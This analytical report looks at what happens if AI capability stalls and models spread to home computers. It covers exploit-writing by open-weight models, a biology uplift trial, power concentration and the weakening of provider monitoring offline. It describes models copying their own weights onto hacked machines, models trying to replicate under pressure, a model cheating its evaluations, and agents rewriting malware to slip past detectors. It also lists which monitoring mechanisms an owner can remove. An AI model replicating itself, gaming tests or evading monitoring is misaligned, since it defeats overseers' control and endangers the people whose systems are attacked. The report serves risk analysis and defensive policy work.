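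Epoch AI then tested GLM-5.3 on a realistic target, the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes security fixes in the browser's source code before users receive the new version. During this interval, known as the patch gap, an attacker can work out from the fix which flaw it repairs and attack people who don't have the fix yet. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examined whether the model could do all of this alone.

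*Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that an open model produced working exploits for all six software versions tested, which were every version current between September 17 and October 26, 2026. Each exploit was a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, with no action from the visitor beyond loading the page. An attacker could steal saved passwords this way. The model had some simple tools and the information public on the day of release, and it worked without help after one opening instruction. Each success cost about $1,000 in compute. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12.

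Ament and colleagues also report facts that make the result less alarming. The Firefox work cost them over $100,000, including early tests and an offline copy of a realistic environment, though a criminal could avoid some of that expense, such as the precautions that kept the experiments harmless. The attacks on the newest versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's protections, and Mozilla fixed that flaw on October 27. Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed after about $100,000 of compute.

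Anthropic's result on Chrome looks very different. According to the French news site Le Fil IA (2026), the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. The two teams may have set tasks of different difficulty, since attacking a known flaw in one component is much easier than defeating every protection in the version people use.

### Could a home computer repeat the Firefox attacks?

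Epoch AI's researchers ran GLM-5.3 on rented servers. The model is too large for any personal device. It uses the same base as GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters according to SecureWorld's *Alert*, so it needs about 372 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter.

GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. At 4 bits per parameter, it needs about 160 GB. At 2.3 bits, the average in the compressed version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, it would need about 92 GB and would fit on a laptop with 128 GB. It might not hack as well in that form, since earlier low-bit models lost much of their ability on long agent tasks. In *a year to fix security*, a programmer who writes as jyn estimates that hardware to run the model properly costs $5,000 to $15,000. That hardware would generate 20 to 45 tokens a second.

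A home attacker would struggle to work fast enough to exploit the patch gap. If GLM-5.3 costs about as much per token as AISI estimated for GLM-5.2, $1,000 buys roughly 2.2 billion tokens. If the model wrote 2% of them, which is consistent with the limit implied by AISI's Opus runs, it would write about 44 million tokens. jyn's home machine would need between 11 and 25 days to write that many, even if Flash were as good as the full model. Firefox now ships an update every week, so the fix would usually reach users before the attacker had finished. A more efficient method or a lucky early attempt would shorten the time, but this rough estimate suggests that a home user would be short of compute as well as capability for this attack.

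Slow hardware matters less when an attacker can leave a machine running, because many organisations take months to install fixes. If Flash really can build an attack for $20.40, one home computer could probably build one too.

Reliability over long runs is a further limit. In AISI's simulated company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to plan over a long task. jyn reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. But GLM-5.3 led the published results on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws. So the best open-weight models had caught up at finding weaknesses but not yet at exploiting them.

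The security company Irregular found another kind of unreliability in the open-weight model GLM-5.3. The model succeeded at multistage attacks but broke its instructions in separate evaluations (Pogorelec, 2026: *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). An attacker who can't trust an agent to follow instructions has to watch it, which brings back some of the labour the agent was meant to save.

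The rate at which models shrink suggests roughly when these limits might ease. If the model size needed for a given capability shrinks by a factor of three to ten each year, a model as good as GLM-5.3 Flash would fit on a 32 GB gaming card in 8 to 18 months, and one as good as the full GLM-5.3 in 13 to 27 months. The later dates seem more likely, because these rates come from general benchmarks and open-weight models have usually lagged longer in hacking. Lawfare already urges governments to prepare for everyone to have a model as strong as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on their desk.

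### Why a flood of attacks had not followed

Criminals were interested in open-weight models well before these tests. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get around GLM-5.2's restrictions. But by October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, no serious attack had been publicly attributed to that model. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, gave this as a reason not to ban open models.

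A month is a short time, and the quiet may reflect poor visibility, since investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, particularly if it ran on the attacker's own hardware. It may also mean that criminals needed more than the ability to write exploits. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, describes a criminal economy with specialists who sell access to hacked networks, handle payments and trade hacking tools. Saxe thinks no single task holds back most of this economy, but private AI agents could transform it by helping with many tasks at once.

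If Saxe is right, strong exploit-writing alone would change less than the Firefox result suggests, and an agent that is good at everything would change more. A criminal with such an agent still has to turn access into money, usually through extortion or fraud, so the limits on those crimes still apply. Spies and vandals don't need to make money, so they are limited more by capability.

A lack of AI capability therefore limits hackers more than fraudsters, at least against well-defended software, so hackers would gain more from the spread of strong models to personal devices. Criminals have long had tools that can break into badly defended targets, such as a small company that has ignored updates for a year. A home model would increase the number of people able to use those tools.

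### Biology

Building a dangerous virus takes knowledge, and language models contain a lot of it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether that knowledge helps beginners do real laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off, and 76 to a group that could use the internet but no AI.

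Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each person had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers modelled the tasks on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. They gave no instruction beyond safety training and judged the results without knowing who had used AI. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

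| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, though the one in cell culture comes close (P = 0.059). The AI group finished cell culture about six days earlier. They also got further on average, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. A statistical model that pools all the tasks estimates that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

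So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from these models but weak evidence against a moderate one.

For the three core tasks together, the statistical model gives a ratio of 1.3 between the success rates with and without AI, with an upper limit of 2.35. Since 6.6% succeeded with the internet alone, this implies about 9% with AI, or about 16% at the upper limit. The participants worked in a laboratory that someone else had built and stocked, so they did not have to buy restricted materials or set up equipment. They also did not have to join the steps into one project or risk handling a lethal virus,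 because the one they used was harmless. A real attacker would face all of these difficulties. Each would lower the chance of success, and a language model helps little with most of them.

### What stronger models might change in biology

The trial approximates what a good gaming PC could offer a beginner in 2026. One of the models it used was OpenAI's o3, and by February 2026 a model that fits on a gaming graphics card with 32 GB of memory matched o3 on a broad index. The trial may overstate the PC's usefulness, since small models recall fewer facts than large ones with the same index score, and the participants could also choose among several larger models.

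A stall beginning in late 2026 would eventually put much stronger models on home computers, and the trial gives reason to expect these models to help more. Participants struggled most to get useful help with the DNA task, where models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models make fewer such errors of knowledge and analysis, and Hong and colleagues mention newer AI tools built for biology that already reduce them.

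More than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells. Experts had expected this to be hard for beginners because it depends on touch, habit and a trained eye, which people normally learn from a mentor. If such tacit skill is a weaker barrier than experts thought, more of the remaining difficulty may lie in planning and troubleshooting, where AI can help.

However, better models would not necessarily make beginners more capable. People who used the AI more did not succeed more often in cell culture, and the AI group became less confident during the trial that the AI was useful. Novices often can't tell when an answer is wrong or think of the next question to ask. A stronger model that asks its own questions and checks photographs of the work could partly overcome these problems. Machines that automate laboratory steps could reduce them further, but few people have such machines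 at home.

Hands-on work, materials and laboratory access therefore remained the main limits at the mid-2025 level of AI. Having a model of that level on every gaming PC adds little to what a beginner can already find online. The effect of a late-2026 model is much less certain, but it would probably matter most to people who already have training and a laboratory, because they can spot the model's mistakes and have the equipment to follow its advice.

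### How the domains compare

The four domains in the table differ in what a person with a good home model would still lack.

| Domain | Can a model on a personal device do the AI's part? | Main limit on an offender | What wider access adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake images and voices | Yes, since 2019 for still images | Little beyond law and willingness | Little for still images, more for video and live calls |
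| Fraud and influence operations | Yes for single messages, unproven for long deceptions | Accounts, ways to move money, attention and trust | Cheaper labour and less risk of detection |
| Hacking | Easy targets yes, well-defended software probably not in 2026 | Capability and compute, then victims' defences | The most, and it grows with the level of the frontier |
| Biological weapons | Knowledge partly, laboratory work no | Skill, materials and a laboratory | Little at the mid-2025 level, uncertain above it |

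The capability level at which the frontier stalls matters far more in the lower two rows. Email fraud would look much the same whether the frontier had stopped in 2024 or 2026, because the small models available in either case write good enough messages. For hacking, if the frontier had stopped in early 2024, the available models could not have built the Firefox attacks.

The number of offenders also affects the domains differently. In fraud, harm grows with each new offender until victims become harder to find or more careful. Hackers who use the same open-weight model to search the same browser for flaws would often find the same ones, and one update would stop many of their attacks. Ten thousand home users are therefore less dangerous to Firefox than ten thousand separate experts would be. The danger is greater for the many small organisations that each have different weaknesses and install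 updates late.

In biology, the number of successes matters much more than the number of attempts, because a single release of a contagious virus could harm people everywhere. Even a small increase in a very low probability of success would therefore matter, and a trial with nine successes among 153 people can't measure an increase that small.

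## Which risks would recede, and what if progress resumed?

A stall with wide access would also have benefits. A few companies and governments would have less control over AI, and the risks from rapid progress at the frontier would ease.

### The case for spreading capability

Neil Thompson, the MIT researcher who wrote *Meek Models* with Gundlach and colleagues, contrasts two scenarios in a set of slides. If only big models have advanced capabilities, AI becomes a natural monopoly, an industry so expensive to enter that a few companies or countries dominate it. Developing countries fall far behind, and owners have to guard their models closely, because running a stolen model costs much less than training one. If small models have advanced capabilities too, the technology spreads widely, its environmental footprint shrinks, and both developing countries and cybercriminals get better tools.

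The Intelligence Curse, an online essay series, makes the political case for the second world. The "curse" is that governments and companies lose much of their reason to invest in people once AI does the work. The series proposes spreading AI that makes individuals more productive, so that powerful institutions keep needing them. It compares this with the personal computer, without which computing would have kept helping large companies and bureaucracies consolidate power. It recommends models that small firms can easily fine-tune, ways for people to own their data and, eventually, a graphics card in every home. It also recommends lengthening the period in which humans and AI do complementary work, which a stall would do.

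Whether small models really catch up depends on how one measures ability, according to Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up to *Meek Models*. Suppose P(C) is the performance that effective compute C buys. A small developer's compute grows by a factor a each year and a large developer's by a bigger factor b. Fogelson and colleagues call a metric "meek" if the gap between them always disappears in the long run:

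P(bᵗ × C₀) − P(aᵗ × C₀) → 0

Any metric with a maximum is meek, because both developers eventually approach that maximum. A metric without a maximum is meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log C), which rises only from 3.8 to 4.1 as compute C increases from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

The same ability can be meek on one metric and not on another. If each step of a task fails with probability ε, the longest task a model can finish half the time has n steps:

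n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69 ÷ ε

Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises success per step only from 99% to 99.9%, but it lengthens the task an AI agent can finish without error half the time from 69 steps to about 690. A programmer who checks an agent's work every hour cares mostly about success per step. One who wants to delegate a month of work cares about task length, and would keep paying for the larger model. In chess, the weaker system is usually enough, since a cheap smartphone can beat any world champion even though stronger engines exist.

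Fogelson and colleagues assume that the largest developers keep gaining from extra compute, which would no longer be true under frozen capability. Under frozen spending, the gap between large and small developers could grow on some metrics. Suppose a large developer's model can handle ten-hour tasks and a small developer's one-hour tasks. If better algorithms and chips quadruple both, the gap grows from 9 hours to 36. The claim that a stall would spread power is therefore much stronger for frozen capability than for frozen spending.

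### Why power could stay concentrated

Even if everyone had the same model, large companies could still run far more copies and pay less per answer, because data centres pool requests from many users. The Intelligence Curse acknowledges this cost advantage and notes that putting a graphics card in every home depends on prices.

Large companies would also keep their users' data and the products those users already rely on. Personal computers reached most homes in rich countries, but one company, Microsoft, supplied the operating system for most of these machines. Ahn (2026), in *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC*, expects a similar division for AI, with personal devices adapting models to their owners while a few central organisations still train the most advanced ones.

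A small lead in capability can also be very valuable when the best performer wins everything, as in some government contracts, financial trading or the race to a scientific discovery. If capability stalled, this advantage would weaken, since no company could stay ahead for long by having a better model. Advantages in quantity, data and distribution would remain, and these may be enough to keep most of the profit with a few companies.

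Power could also shift from companies to governments. The Intelligence Curse accepts that the threat of misuse gives states a reason to centralise control. It cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea for a world where ordinary people could cause mass catastrophe: everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI checks the recordings for suspicious behaviour. It expects that a large attack that clearly involved AI would lead to dramatic moves towards central control. So one such attack from a home computer might concentrate more power than years of wider access had dispersed.

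### Racing and loss of control

Developers race because a better model brings customers and investment. If capability froze, a larger training run would gain them almost nothing, so they would have less reason to cut safety testing short in order to release first. If only spending froze, the race would slow, but developers would still have a reason to compete because better algorithms would still produce better models.

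Competition would move to products. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives social media as an example of how this can go wrong. Competition from TikTok pushed its rivals to put more recommendations in their feeds, and the harm was hard to trace to any one product. The essay argues that a race between countries to adopt unsafe AI is less of a danger, because accidents mostly hurt the country that allows them. That argument leaves out military AI and cyberattacks, where the harm falls on someone else.

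The risk of losing control to a system far beyond today's would recede for as long as nobody could build one. Fogelson and colleagues offer a simple way to see why progress makes misbehaviour more dangerous. If a model misbehaves in a fraction ε of cases, and the harm per case grows by a factor r each year, expected harm is proportional to:

H = ε × rᵗ

If r is 2, developers must halve the rate of misbehaviour, ε, every year to keep expected harm constant. In a stall, r would be close to 1, so reductions in ε would lower expected harm, and researchers could study the same models for years.

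Wide access complicates this, because thousands of people would be running models they had modified themselves. Fogelson and colleagues point out that spreading near-frontier models is alarming if one badly behaved model is enough to cause a catastrophe, but may help if well-behaved models can defend against bad ones, since the average model's behavior then matters more. The Intelligence Curse takes the second view and argues that an AI system trying to seize power would find it harder if everyone else also had capable AI. This holds only if the system could not improve itself extremely fast, an assumption that a stall would make safer.

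*AI as Normal Technology* describes a dilemma for governments. Restricting access might contain an uncontrollable superintelligence but would concentrate power, while encouraging open models would disperse power but could release such a system. A stall would suspend the dilemma because there would be no superintelligence to release, and the case for open models would look stronger. If progress resumed, the risk of releasing a superintelligence would return, but the models and hardware would already have spread.

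### Dependence on providers

A person who has a model's weights can keep using it whatever its developer decides. The newsletter *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents* describes avoiding commercial desktop agents for highly confidential work, partly because a provider can change its data-retention policy overnight, as Anthropic had just done when it released its Fable model.

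Ahn argues more broadly that reliance on one model creates fragility. If every investment firm used the same central model, one mistaken assumption could move the whole market at once, whereas many locally adapted models would make different mistakes. Home models may still share blind spots, however, because most descend from a few open-weight families and developers often distil them from the same few teachers. A model on a personal device also keeps its flaws, including any that a provider would have corrected, until its owner replaces it.

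### Complacency during a plateau

Leicht, a policy researcher, argued in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* (August 2024) that a plateau can create risks of its own. With few striking advances to react to, politicians would lose interest in regulation, while companies would press them to remove rules in order to restart growth. Leicht also feared a "boy-who-cried-wolf" effect, in which people take the plateau as proof that earlier warnings were wrong and stop trusting the people who gave them.

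Leicht was writing when investors had begun to ask whether AI would ever make money, but the plateau did not come. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems reproduced published research results on the CORE-Bench test about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the test's ceiling fifteen months later. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks for at least 16 hours. Leicht's argument about complacency therefore remains a prediction, because nobody has seen how governments would react to a plateau in this generation of AI.

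There is now evidence on some of the warnings he had in mind. He imagined that the next models might not help bioterrorists, or that useful agents might not arrive within a few years. Agents did arrive, and by 2026 they could turn security fixes into working attacks. In biology, the 2025 laboratory trial found no significant advantage for beginners. A stall starting now would probably damage the credibility of warnings about biology most, even though the evidence there is too weak to be reassuring.

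Complacency would be especially harmful in a stall where capability kept spreading to personal devices. Politicians and journalists tend to notice record-breaking new models. They would have much less to notice as home computers slowly caught up with models several years old, even though the number of people with dangerous capabilities would grow fastest then. Leicht advises governments to build up expert staff who can follow the field through quiet periods, and campaigners not to overstate what the next model will do.

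### The overhang

Leicht also worried that resources would pile up unused during a plateau, making progress abrupt when it resumed. Chips would keep getting cheaper because many industries want them, and the energy supply and the pool of trained people would keep growing. He asks readers to imagine language models first appearing when computing was 100 times more cost-efficient.

At the growth rates given earlier in this report, a 100-fold gain would take almost 14 years if only chips improved (1.4-fold a year), and a little over three if algorithms also improved (threefold a year). At the combined rate of 4.2-fold a year, a dollar would buy about 1,300 times as much effective compute after a five-year stall. Frontier developers gained about twelvefold a year before the stall, so this would equal almost three years of normal progress. They could use the stored gain as soon as something made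 compute productive again.

This is probably an upper estimate. Some of the better algorithms might not suit a new kind of model, and hardware prices for home users rose in 2026 rather than falling. The overhang would build up only if capability were frozen while efficiency improved, or if a legal cap held back training runs. If only spending were frozen, developers would use each efficiency gain as it came, so no overhang would build up. In that case, a sudden tenfold increase in budgets would add a little under one year of progress at the old rate.

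A stall beginning in late 2026 would also leave AI agents that can do research work, a resource Leicht did not discuss. In the simple model Tadepalli uses, ten times as much research labour speeds up software progress about 3.5-fold. Those agents would not have ended the stall by themselves, but once someone had a new idea, they could test and refine it very quickly.

Finally, Leicht argues that the serious weaknesses of early language models did little damage because few people relied on them. After a plateau, a new model would enter a world that already depended on AI, and its faults would have less time to show in small trials. Personal devices would shorten this time further, because replacing a model file takes no longer than downloading a new one, and software built around the old model could often use the new one immediately.

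### Who could take part in a restart?

A new method that ended a stall would not have to come from a large company. Barnett found that many past innovations needed only a handful of chips to develop. After a long stall, many more people would also have suitable hardware, good models to work from and AI agents to help.

The effects of renewed progress would depend on the method behind it. If the method needed huge new training runs, the owners of data centres would pull ahead again, and models on personal devices would once more lag well behind. Few developers would then be building frontier models, and governments could still find them. If the method improved existing models through a short extra round of training, as when Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the base of GLM-5.2, many holders of open weights could apply it themselves, and the frontier might advance in many places at once.

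Slowing down such an advance would be very difficult. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in several countries, to agree. If each developer independently had a 90% chance of agreeing, five developers would all agree 59% of the time, and twenty would do so only 12% of the time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that restraint through a few companies is already brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Governments would have largely lost that chokepoint by the time progress resumed.

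Gundlach and colleagues describe a "governance window", a period in which large organisations have far better models than everyone else. Trusted organisations can use it to learn how to handle powerful models before those models become common, but small groups can also use it to accumulate power. A long stall would close the window. A restart that needed huge training runs would open a new one, but a restart through cheap improvements to open-weight models might not.

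### Models that copy themselves

Some copies of a released model might eventually copy themselves to other computers and keep running there outside human control, which researchers call autonomous replication.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) showed that open-weight models could carry out the whole process in a laboratory. After one human instruction, a model broke into a deliberately vulnerable machine, copied its own weights there and started a working copy. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 succeeded in 16 of the 48 attempts in which it did not refuse. In one demonstration, copies made further copies, three in succession, in under three hours. The conditions were easy because every target had one simple flaw and no defences, and every machine had a data-centre chip.

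Air and colleagues measured whether models can replicate, not whether they would try without being told to. They cite earlier work in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a computing cluster and were under pressure to keep a service running. A criminal could also tell a model to replicate. Developers have nevertheless lowered the priority of this risk. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up releases, and Anthropic removed it from the thresholds for one tier of its safeguards.

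*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026), an Anthropic study, tested whether models could spread across cheap household electronics, such as smart ovens and television boxes. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models managed the whole process in simplified tests that left out some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

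The two studies are consistent, because a small model can succeed against an easy target with powerful hardware and still fail on varied, weak devices. Neither shows that a model could spread through well-defended networks. Anthropic had found no uncontrolled program of this kind, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警告：小型AI模型数月内或实现自我复制，能推理、难关停* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

If a self-replicating AI did appear, nobody could stop it by shutting down a single server. Zhou and Freeman expect it to spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling over days. If it doubled every five days, one copy would become 64 in a month, and defenders would have to clean about 13% of the affected devices every day to stop the growth. That may be easy for a company's computers but hard for household electronics that nobody updates. The supply of vulnerable devices would also limit the spread.

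Such copies would not become more capable just by multiplying. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), a study of very small models that write the code and data to train their own successors, explains that copying a file of weights produces no evolution, because the copy is perfect. An agent can still pass on notes and better tools to its copies, so their behaviour could change while the weights stayed the same. During a stall, defenders would at least face the same underlying models for years. If progress resumed, anyone who wanted to release a self-copying program could build it on a stronger model.

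## What happens to monitoring when the model runs offline?

Defenders can stop misuse of a model sooner if someone detects it early. In 2026 the companies that host AI models did much of this detection, but they cannot detect misuse of a model that runs on a user's own computer.

### How a provider finds misuse

Hosted monitoring starts with a log of each request and the account that sent it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Google's Vertex AI service keeps them for 90 days, or 60 for some of the strongest models. OpenAI lets approved customers opt out of content storage, so even hosted monitoring has gaps.

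Software then searches the traffic. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists among its tools classifiers (models trained to sort text into categories), larger reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. Trained staff read flagged conversations in context and look at the account's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, investigate further, or close the account and any others the same person holds. If a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI tells the police.

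The companies publish some of the results:

| Company | Measure | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accounts banned for any reason | January–June 2025 | 690,000 |
| Anthropic | Accounts banned for hacking, in one study | March 2025–March 2026 | 832 |
| OpenAI | Child-safety reports to the US clearing house for such cases | January–June 2026 | 126,597 |
| OpenAI | Government requests for user data | July–December 2025 | 309 |
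| OpenAI | Government requests for user data | January–June 2026 | 794 |

The figures for early 2026, from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, may not cover the whole half-year. The ban totals come from Anthropic (2025). The company also received 35,000 appeals in the same six months. Anthropic found the 832 hackers' accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators. Police and other agencies also rely on the logs. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 209 of 309 requests.

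Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which the provider's logs revealed research that investigators could not have seen from the attacks alone. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had Claude search for flaws in security products and network equipment around the clock. AI agents took the software apart, guessed where it was weak, wrote attack code and tested it on copies in a laboratory. In one month, one of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws that were previously unknown. The group targeted about fifty organisations. Its requests included thousands of calls, often one straight after another, to a decompiler, a tool that turns a finished program back into readable code. Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring for similar activity.

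Monitoring can also fail after the software has flagged the right account. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged the account of a person who, according to Canadian police, killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge the following February. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that staff reviewed and closed the account but did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, explained in a letter to a Canadian minister that reviewers had not identified credible and imminent planning. After the killings OpenAI discovered a second account belonging to the suspect, which its system for catching returning offenders had missed. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police and would now refer the first one.

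Attackers can also hide behind other people's accounts. Anthropic describes a politically motivated hacker who attacked European parties and media for a month using stolen API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a hosted model. The requests seemed to the provider to come from the keys' legitimate owners.

### What a cloud company can see

When someone rents a server to run an open-weight model, the cloud company knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. Ansari cites a proposal by Egan and Heim that the US government require cloud companies to verify the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, as banks must verify theirs under anti-money-laundering rules.

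Such checks suit a few large customers who rent thousands of chips for months. Ansari notes that running a model instead involves huge numbers of small requests, often sent by other programs. Cost alone wouldn't reveal many serious attacks either. The $1,000 of compute behind each of Epoch AI's Firefox exploits would look like an ordinary bill for a small company.

Billing records are more useful once investigators have a suspect. One criminal in Anthropic's report used ten rented Amazon servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys. Amazon could link those servers to an account regardless of which AI model the criminal used, though that account might also have been stolen.

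Some networks split a single request among many strangers' computers, so no one operator holds the whole conversation. Ansari considers these networks harder to monitor than a cloud company but easier than a home computer, because each network still has an identity that someone could check.

### The same steps on a home computer

When a model runs on a home computer, no company handles the conversations, so almost none of the steps described above happen. The program that runs the model may save conversations to disk, but no classifier scans them unless the user installs one, and no staff review them. Police can't ask a provider for the records, so they have to find the device.

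Ansari's taxonomy lists twenty mechanisms for monitoring a running model, verifying what it did or restricting it. Ansari calls fifteen of them "currently deployable", which means only that at least one large provider already uses the underlying technology. Ansari also rates each mechanism against adversaries in four roles, at three levels of capability. The two roles that matter most here are the user, who sends requests, and the deployer, who runs the model.

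| Adversary's capability | Mechanisms adequate against a user | Mechanisms adequate against a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Medium | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| High (such as a state) | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home is both user and deployer, so the weaker column of ratings applies. Even those ratings are too optimistic, because they assume that the deployer works through a commercial platform. Ansari does not rate home use and concludes that a model on a consumer machine with no network supervisor has no shared monitoring.

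The next table covers all twenty mechanisms. The last column is an inference from Ansari's definitions.

| Mechanism | Readiness at large providers | On the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Counting tokens and reasoning tokens | In use | The count stays on the machine |
| Recording the customer's identity and the server's region | In use | No customer account or rented server exists |
| Sorting work by which experts a model activates | 2–3 years | The owner can switch off or delete the record |
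| Measuring power and cost per request | Speculative | The load looks much like a video game |
| Certificate from a protected area of the chip | 2–3 years | Possible on suitable chips if the owner cooperates |
| Cryptographic proof or certificate for each output | 5–10 years | Possible if the owner cooperates |
| Signed records of an agent's tool calls | In use | No provider is there to sign them |
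| Published test results | In use | Valid for the original model but not for a modified copy |
| Readable reasoning and lists of sources | In use | Only the owner sees them |
| Access rules, rate limits, regional limits, remote shutdown | In use | Nobody can apply them |
| Output filters, limits on agents' actions, isolated test environments | In use | The owner can remove them |

### Signals that remain

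An offline model still leaves evidence when its output reaches other people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case that happens to test how much. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. Other documents from the user mentioned trials of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on the operators' own machines, but OpenAI could not confirm them.

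OpenAI's investigators searched for the hashtag named in the report and found it on several websites, along with matching cartoons and accounts created at about the same time. According to the user, social media companies had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. The remaining posts had very small audiences, and the most popular cartoon on the art site Pixiv had 108 views.

So people outside the AI companies can detect and limit an influence campaign whichever model produced its content. But OpenAI knew which hashtag to look for only because the user had put the report into ChatGPT. If the operators had edited their reports with Qwen as well, investigators would have had to connect the accounts without that clue.

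AI-generated posts need **social media accounts** to reach an audience, and platforms can look for coordinated or fake accounts without knowing where the text came from. In another of OpenAI's cases, a Russian network generated seven posts from one prompt, and investigators found six of them on X under different accounts. One had over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, and another had 57 views from an account with 827. Operators know that platforms look for such accounts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that one group that used ChatGPT wrote a plan for keeping backup accounts and making fake personas look ordinary.

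A model hub such as Hugging Face records which files people download and from which network addresses. The hub can't tell from this record whether a user is a criminal or a student, and one download is enough for years of use. People can also get the file from a mirror site or copy it from a friend's disk. None of the cases in this section began with a download record.

**App stores** have more control, because Apple or Google can remove an app and block its developer. Google also scans Android phones for known harmful apps by default. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that this scanning protects users from known versions of PROMPTSPY, a spying program that uses an AI model to operate the victim's phone. But because the scanner looks for particular harmful programs, it would not flag an ordinary chat app that can load any model. PC owners can also install software without a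 store.

**Payments** can expose crimes committed for money. A romance scam run from Cambodia bought social media adverts aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf and yachts, then collected victims' money by bank transfer or digital wallet. OpenAI learned this from the scammers' use of ChatGPT, but the advertising company and the banks had their own records. Running a local model costs only electricity, so banks have no record of payments for the model itself. Scammers can also ask for cryptocurrency, and spies or harassers may never ask for money.

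**Traces on victims' systems** are probably the most useful evidence for hacking. Google found attack code for an unknown flaw in a popular administration tool, which criminals planned to use on a mass scale. Its analysts concluded that an AI model had helped because the code contained long, teaching-style comments and an invented severity score. They did not think the attackers had used Google's own Gemini models. Google's warning to the software's maker may have prevented the attack. However, an attacker could easily delete such comments, and they don't show which model wrote the code or where that model ran.

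Attackers can also use AI to erase technical traces. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware, then rewrote and rebuilt it until they no longer did. Even so, defenders had already found part of the operation by other means. In July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report, Microsoft published an account of how the group stole data through hotel Wi-Fi.

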